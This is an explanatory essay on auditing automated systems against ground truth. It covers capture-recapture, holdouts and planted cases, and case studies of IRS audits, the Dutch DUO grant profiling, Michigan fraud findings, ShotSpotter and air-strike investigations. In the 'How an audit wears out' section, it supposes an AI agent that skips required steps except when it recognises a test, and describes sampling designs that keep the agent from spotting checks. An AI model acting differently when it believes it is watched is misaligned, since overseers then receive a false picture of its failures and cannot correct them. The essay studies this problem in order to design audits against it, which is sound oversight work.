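The method is called capture-recapture. Suppose an employee who has never seen the agent's flags finds 500 overcharges in a different way, and 300 of them are among the 1,400 the agent caught. The agent caught 60% of this independent set, so the total is about 1,400/0.6, or 2,333, close to the audit's 2,380.

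The formula assumes that cases found in the first search are no more likely than others to turn up in the second. Two police lists break this assumption if both depend on where officers patrol. Suppose two areas have 1,000 crimes each. In the patrolled area, each list contains half the crimes and they share 250. In the neglected area, each contains 5% and they share an average of 2.5. Combining the areas gives 550 × 550/252.5, or about 1,200 crimes instead of the actual 2,000, so the records look more complete than they are. Applying the formula to each area separately would correct this. But if patrols never enter the second area, both lists are empty there and the formula gives 1,000, as if the area had no crime.

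If the second searcher avoids invoices that the agent has flagged, the overlap shrinks and the estimate of the total becomes far too large. Pairing a patrol list with a survey of victims would be better than pairing two patrol lists, though victims who distrust the police might be missing from both the list and the survey.

### Planted cases and holdout groups

A company can also plant cases whose answers it already knows. Suppose it adds 100 false invoices to the agent's queue, with payment blocked, and the agent flags 80. The company can calculate this detection rate without an investigation, and it can plant rare but costly frauds that a random sample of 1,000 would probably miss. But the 80% rate is only for invoices that the company invented. In the random audit, the estimated rate for real cases was 59%, so the planted invoices were probably easier to spot. Copies of real past overcharges,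 with new names and dates, would be a fairer test.

Planted overcharges test how well the auditors detect real ones. If auditors catch 40 of 50 planted overcharges, the company can estimate that they miss about one in five real ones. Planted cases can't show how common overcharges are, since the company decides how many to plant.

To measure the agent's influence, the company needs a *holdout group*, a randomly chosen set of cases that the agent leaves alone. None of these methods can measure it, because an audit shows only what happened while the agent was at work. The company should draw the group by supplier rather than by invoice, because a supplier who becomes more careful after a complaint will do so on every invoice. Suppose that 3% of 5,000 holdout invoices are overcharges, compared with 2.4% of those the agent handles. The agent may be deterring overcharges, but the company would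 need a larger group to be confident. The 0.6-point difference is only about one and a half times its standard error, even before allowing for the tendency of invoices from the same supplier to be similar.

Holdouts are also useful when an agent retrains on its own results. If a video service keeps some viewers on a fixed ranking, it gets data that its current model did not shape, and it can see how far those viewers diverge from the rest. The service must keep the two groups' data separate, because pooled records would hide a feedback loop, as they would have in the Los Angeles patrol trial.

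### What random checks cost, and who bears the cost

If each check takes ten minutes and an auditor's time costs $40 an hour, 1,000 checks cost about $6,700. At the rate found in the sample, finding one missed overcharge takes 100 checks and costs about $670. If the average overcharge is $200, random checking costs more than it recovers. But the company can also use the sample to estimate that the agent misses about $196,000 in overcharges a year, and from that work out how much a better agent would be worth. Managers who judge an audit by the errors it catches will tend to cancel it or redirect it to suspicious cases, and so lose that estimate. In partial monitoring terms, the audit is a paid observation that can move a problem from the "hopeless" class to the "hard" class.

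Random audits are harder to justify ethically when the cases are people. A random search burdens someone nobody suspects, and a random loan may leave a borrower with a debt they can't repay. Supporters can reply that a random draw spreads the burden evenly, while a biased system keeps searching the same groups and never produces the evidence that would expose its bias. This argument is strong for checks that burden people little, such as a second look at a file, but much weaker for a roadside search, where the harm includes fear and humiliation and the person searched may gain nothing from a better estimate.

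Auditors can often reduce the burden of an audit while still sampling at random. They can ask a random sample of residents about crime instead of searching a random sample of drivers. A lender can offer small loans to a few randomly chosen applicants it would have refused, and agree not to pursue those who default. Auditors can also give the most burdensome cases a lower but nonzero chance of selection and correct for it with weights.

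Holdouts raise a similar question, because some people go without a service that could help them. Withholding an untested program from some patients is easier to defend while doctors don't know whether it helps. Once good evidence shows that it does, the holdout should shrink or end, even though this will make the effects of later changes to the program harder to measure.

### How an audit wears out

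Suppose the company trains its agent on the ten missed overcharges, then tests it on the same 1,000 invoices, and the agent catches all ten. By the rule of three, the rate of missed overcharges would seem to be below 0.3%, but the agent may have learned only those ten cases and still miss nearly all of the other 970. The company can use old audit cases to improve the agent, but it needs a fresh random sample to measure the improvement.

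An audit can understate failures if the agent recognises it. Suppose an agent skips required steps in 10% of ordinary runs but never in runs it thinks are tests. If it recognises 80% of the test runs, the audit will show a failure rate of 2%. The best protection is to sample the agent's ordinary work after it has finished, so that nothing marks a case as special while the agent is handling it. Planted cases have to be in the queue beforehand, so they need to look like ordinary ones. An agent that expects checks everywhere might behave well everywhere, but the audit's results would then hold only while it kept expecting them.

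If suppliers learn that auditors never look at invoices below $500, some will split a large overcharge into several small ones. The company can safely publish how many invoices it checks, but it should keep secret which ones it selects and make every type eligible.

An audit also loses value when the agent or its surroundings change. Software can flag unusual inputs between audits, but *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that these alarms can't show how much performance has fallen unless someone checks new cases against the truth. If the company spreads 1,000 checks over a year, it makes about 83 a month. At an overcharge rate of 1%, those would find less than one overcharge on average, so even a doubling of the rate could easily go unnoticed for months. The company would do better to check a small sample continuously and add a large one whenever it updates the agent.

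## What ground-truth audits have found, and what the law requires

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, already runs random audits of the kind the invoice company needed. In most of its audits, it picks returns that look wrong and asks for the missing money. In its National Research Program, it instead draws returns at random within different groups of taxpayers and examines them almost line by line. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by Congress's auditors, explains that the IRS uses these audits to help estimate how much tax people fail to pay on time. For 2014 to 2016, the estimate was $496 billion a year, or 15% of the tax owed.

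Examiners in the random audits also miss errors, so the IRS adds a statistical correction for them. GAO reports that this correction nearly doubles an estimate for individual taxpayers.

### Which tax errors to look for

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, used 71,878 random audits from 2010 to 2014 to explain a racial gap in ordinary audits. The IRS doesn't record race, so they estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from names and neighbourhoods. They calculated the gap in two ways, one likely to be too low and the other too high, and found that the IRS had audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. To check this, they matched about 2.5 million taxpayers in North Carolina to voter records that state people's race.

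The gap was concentrated among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers with low or middle incomes. The team could not explain the gap from the ordinary audits because of selective observation, but they could use the random audits to simulate other ways of choosing whom to audit. Each simulated rule in the table would have led to audits of about 1.45% of claimants, the same share the IRS audited.

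| Returns chosen for audit | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS choices for 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest true overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted total of unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest true total of unpaid tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The direction of the gap depends on which kind of error the IRS looks for. Black claimants more often claimed a child they were not entitled to (27%, compared with 16% of others), and such mistakes lead to large overclaims of credits. The largest amounts of unpaid tax came from people who hid so much business income that they appeared poor enough for the credit, and these people were disproportionately not Black. The choice of what to predict caused much of the harm, as it did with the hospital software that predicted medical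 cost.

A selection program can also choose between looking for returns likely to contain any overclaim above a set size and looking for those with the most dollars overclaimed. Elzayn and colleagues found no evidence that this choice drove the racial gap. Prediction errors probably did add to the gap, since it was wider than it would have been with perfect knowledge of credit overclaims. For example, the birth certificates of children claimed by Black taxpayers more often lacked information about the father, which the IRS uses to check eligibility.

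*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) looks at income instead of race. It finds that about 1.2% of taxpayers with almost no income were audited for 2014, or about 0.7% excluding audits aimed specifically at eligibility for the credit.

Switching the target to total unpaid tax would raise the cost of auditing credit claimants nearly tenfold if the number of audits stayed the same, because more of the audits would be of claimants with substantial business income. Those audits cost the IRS about $370 each, compared with about $23 for other claimants. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that the extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost, but the IRS would probably have to audit fewer claimants at first because it has a limited number of trained examiners.

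The IRS could not have detected the problem with its own performance measure. According to GAO, the agency mainly judges its program for selecting returns for credit audits by the share of audits that change nothing on the return. That share does not measure larger errors on returns the program did not select. GAO also found that some of the program's risk scores dated from 2001.

In a September 2023 letter to the Senate, the IRS (2023) said its internal work had confirmed the general findings on race. It planned to substantially cut mail audits of several credits, had changed how its risk scores use information about where children live, and was testing two other ways of selecting cases.

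### Random checks of Dutch students

The Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 it used a points system to decide whom to investigate for claiming this grant while living at home. The system gave more points to students who were younger, in vocational education or registered near their parents. Staff used the scores and written instructions to choose students for home visits.

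DUO had also investigated random samples of 387 students in 2014 and 293 in 2017. It later hired Algorithm Audit, a non-profit, to study the whole process. Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) ("Preventing bias") reports misuse by 3.6% of the first sample and 3.8% of the second. Among students selected through the usual process, the rate was 38.9% in 2014 and 35.3% in 2019, about ten times the rate in the random samples.

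DUO still missed most of the misuse. If 3.6% of the 248,649 students with the grant in 2014 were misusing it, that was about 9,000 students, or roughly 5,000 to 15,000 allowing for sampling error. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that DUO had manually reviewed only 3,179 students in its data for 2014 and 2019 combined. Even if 38.9% of those reviews found misuse, that would be fewer than 1,300 cases. Limited staff may explain this as much as the points system does.

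The random samples also allowed Algorithm Audit to test the three criteria separately. Distance from parents was consistently linked to misuse, but only for some distances. Age was not significantly linked to misuse, and type of education was in 2014 but not in 2017. Algorithm Audit concluded that the evidence did not justify using age or education. But the samples contained only about 25 cases of misuse in total, so the tests could easily have missed a real but modest link, and Algorithm Audit accepts that a larger sample might change the result.

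Human selection made the process more lopsided. Students with the same postcode as their parents had risk scores 3.7 times the average but were 8.3 times as likely as average to get a home visit. Algorithm Audit says this is probably because staff were instructed to look for students living close to their parents, which was already included in the score. If DUO had used the results of those visits to revise its points, the extra visits would have made distance look even more important.

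In 2023 journalists reported that 367 of 376 students whom lawyers had helped in these cases had a migration background, but this covered only students who had sought out those lawyers. The national statistics office then supplied counts of students by origin, in groups large enough to protect their privacy. Holstege and colleagues sorted the 2014 students into three clusters without using data on origin, and compared the clusters with these counts. In one cluster, the points system rated 50% of students as high risk, and an estimated 41% of students had a non-European background. In the cluster with the lowest risk, the figures were 3% and 10%.

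The government stopped the profiling in June 2023, as soon as the press reports appeared. *Kabinetsreactie onderzoek naar controleproces uitwonendenbeurs*, a letter to parliament from the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science, says that DUO has since checked only randomly chosen students. In 2024 the minister apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation.

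### Fraud findings in Michigan and Amsterdam

Michigan's unemployment agency went further than DUO and let a computer system decide who had committed fraud. The system made 53,633 fraud findings between October 2013 and August 2015. When staff re-examined 22,427 of them, they found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017).

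One cause was the averaging of quarterly earnings over every week of the quarter. Suppose someone earns $1,300 a week for the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other eight. The employer reports $6,500 for the quarter, which averages $500 a week, so the claimant seems to have hidden $500 of earnings in every week of unemployment. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of the reversals in a later batch to this kind of averaging.

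That batch had a much lower reversal rate, 47.5% of 14,454 cases. WKAR (2017) reported that by August 2017 the state had reviewed more than 62,000 penalties that people had not appealed, and had reversed about 44,000. The state refunded $20.8 million. A reversal does not always mean the person was innocent, because the agency dropped cases based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and many employers were slow to do so. The review covered only people who had been accused, so it did not measure how much fraud was missed.

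Amsterdam tested Smart Check, a model for picking out welfare applications for further investigation, before relying on it. The model used 15 pieces of information about each application. According to the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, it treated nearly all groups more equally than existing practice did and selected cases better than staff. The city then piloted it on live applications. A 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reported that the pilot, which had ended by mid-2024, found the model neither fair nor effective. Some biases remained, including one against women, and the city abandoned the model.

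The model looked good on historical data but not on new cases. The city learned this during the pilot, before it had built its welfare checks around the model, so the discovery caused little disruption.

### Gunshot alerts and empty streets

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones that detects loud bangs and locates their source. An employee of the vendor, SoundThinking, listens to each recording and alerts the police if it sounds like gunfire. Officers who go to the scene can then look for victims, witnesses or shell casings.

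The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) examined all 50,176 alerts that led to a police response between January 2020 and May 2021. Officers recorded evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, or 9.1% of all alerts and 10.9% of the 41,830 with a recorded outcome. The inspector general also found reports in which officers cited how often alerts occurred in an area when explaining why they had stopped someone. False alarms can then add to suspicion of everyone who lives nearby.

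The New York City Comptroller's June 2024 *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* found that officers confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts as shootings, depending on the month. In June 2023, officers responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 (13%) as shootings, judged 47 unfounded, and could not confirm the other 771.

The same detector, ShotSpotter, met its contract's 90% target in almost every borough, which was based on how many shootings it missed. A detector can miss few shootings by reporting almost every bang, and the contract had no penalty for false alarms.

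According to Smart Cities Dive, SoundThinking objected that the audit used the wrong measures. The company's published reply, *SoundThinking Dispatches NYC Comptroller Report's Misleading Assertions on ShotSpotter* (Bratton, Morial and Clark, 2024), cites a 50% rise in shootings in one week of June 2024. A rise in shootings is a reason to want a good detector, but it doesn't show that ShotSpotter works well.

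A better defence of the detector is that real gunfire can go unconfirmed. A revolver keeps its casings, bullets can land out of sight, and witnesses may not want to talk. The audit alone shows only that the detector was right between 13% and 95% of the time in June 2023, depending on how many of the 771 unconfirmed alerts were real gunfire.

The share of alerts that were right depends on how often officers find evidence after real gunfire, which is unknown. If they find it half the time, the 122 confirmed shootings imply about 244 real ones, and 26% of alerts were right. For 90% of alerts to be right, officers would have to find evidence after only one real shooting in seven. Police could estimate this rate from shootings recorded by security cameras. They could also fire blanks at secret times and places to measure how many shots the microphones miss.

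Emergency calls are a limited check on ShotSpotter's alerts because many shootings go unreported. The Chicago report cites a Brookings Institution study that used ShotSpotter's data to count shootings in Washington and found that residents called the police about only 12.4% of them. If half of those alerts were other noises that nobody reported as gunfire, the true share would be about 25%. ShotSpotter may also make residents less likely to call, since calls about gunfire in St. Louis fell by roughly 30% after the city installed it.

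Neither audit led directly to a decision. Chicago's report made no recommendations, and PBS's *Chicago watchdog harshly criticizes ShotSpotter system* notes that the watchdog complained that police record-keeping obstructed a proper evaluation. The city stopped using ShotSpotter in September 2024 under Mayor Brandon Johnson, who had campaigned against renewing the contract (WBEZ, 2024). New York's auditors recommended a fuller evaluation before any renewal. The police department sought to renew anyway, and the New York City Comptroller returned the contract on procedural grounds and said the audit was not a factor.

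### Visits to bombed buildings

An air force sees its targets mainly from above, before and after a strike. In *The Uncounted* (2017), the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal compared that view with evidence on the ground in northern Iraq, where an American-led coalition was bombing the Islamic State. They visited nearly 150 strike sites. In three areas they searched for every strike, including those that had prompted no complaint, interviewed residents, and examined the debris.

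One in five of the 103 coalition strikes the journalists identified in those areas had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Some victims had been near a real military target. The journalists concluded that in many other cases the coalition had relied on poor or outdated intelligence and mistaken civilians for fighters. The coalition mostly judged reports of civilian deaths from its own strike logs and aerial video, so an error in those records could also hide evidence of the resulting deaths.

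The strikes in the three areas were not a random sample of all strikes, so the rate elsewhere may have been different. The journalists could also reach the sites only after the fighting had moved on. But a modest error in their count could not explain a 31-fold difference.

Old information may also have contributed to a 2026 strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, and Maven, a targeting system made by the software company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports, based on US officials, that blame the school strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

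The software's role in the strike is disputed. Outlook India reported in September 2026 that Palantir says there is no evidence its product was at fault. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time of the strike. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude played. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

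If the press reports are right, having a person make the final decision was not a sufficient safeguard, because someone relying on the same outdated record as the software will repeat its error.

### What made the checks possible

| Audit | Cases examined | Source of truth | Did it include cases the system had ignored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US tax credits | 71,878 random returns | Near line-by-line examination | Yes |
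| Dutch student grants | 680 random students | Investigation of where they lived | Yes |
| Michigan fraud findings | More than 62,000 penalties | Staff review, including wage records | No |
| Chicago gunshot alerts | 50,176 alerts | What officers recorded at the scene | No |
| Iraq air strikes | 103 strikes in three areas | Site visits and interviews | Yes, including strikes without complaints |

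Public money paid for most of these checks. The IRS and DUO drew their own random samples, and Michigan's staff reviewed their agency's earlier decisions. Chicago and New York have watchdogs with the power to demand police records. But in Iraq, two journalists did the checking. The coalition could have funded that work far more easily, though it would not always have been safe to do.

Having random samples was not enough to detect bias. DUO had samples from 2014 and 2017, but Algorithm Audit found no sign that DUO had ever investigated whether its points system was biased. The IRS was likewise conducting thousands of random audits each year before outside researchers and government economists used them to study race. Both studies also needed information about people's origins that the agencies did not hold and that had to be obtained or estimated.

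The systems did not always change because of an audit. Michigan ended automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, more than a year before it published the 93% figure, and the Dutch government stopped its profiling after news reports, eight months before Algorithm Audit's findings. In both cases, the later reviews mattered more for refunds, apologies and compensation than for changing the system. The IRS and Amsterdam are better evidence that a measurement can change a system, probably because each was still choosing how to select cases when the results arrived.

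Plainfield's police ignored their software's predictions, which allowed an unplanned check of the software at almost no cost. Other organisations could do this deliberately by running a new system for a few months without acting on its output, and comparing that output with what happens.

### Legal duties

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into use. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such loop.

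This duty was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, public benefits and some police work, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. On that timetable, Article 15 does not yet bind the developers of these systems.

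Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025, and the postponement does not affect it. It bans AI systems that predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. A program that rates someone as a likely burglar because of age, address and friends would break this rule. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime, for example to help detectives compare a suspect's movements with the time and place of a burglary.

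These provisions do not cover much of what went wrong in the cases above. The ban concerns predictions about people, so it does not cover software like PredPol that marks places. The Act's list of high-risk police uses also concerns individuals, which suggests that Article 15 may not cover the best-studied feedback loop in policing either. Military systems are exempt. Holstege and colleagues name the AI Act among the laws that prohibit profiling like DUO's, but this is open to doubt because the Act's introduction excludes systems that only follow rules written by people.

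Older laws did apply to DUO. DataGuidance reports that the Dutch data protection authority found DUO's profiling violated the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, because the differences in treatment had no objective justification. EU equality law similarly allows a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group only if the rule serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. A random sample can help an agency show that a criterion predicts misuse, or reveal that the agency lacks such evidence, as DUO's sample did for age.

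Articles 5 and 15 do not require random checks of cases that a system did not flag. Article 72 of the AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, but it does not explicitly require data on unflagged cases. Holstege and colleagues mention two other audit laws, New York City's rule for automated hiring tools and the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms. Neither specifically requires a random sample of the people or posts that a system did not flag.

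The clearest such duty in these cases comes from American budget law. Federal agencies must measure how much money they pay out improperly, and Elzayn and colleagues note that this effectively forces the IRS to audit a minimum number of randomly selected returns that claim the Earned Income Tax Credit. The duty comes with the spending, whatever technology the agency uses, so it would still apply if IRS staff chose all other audits by hand.
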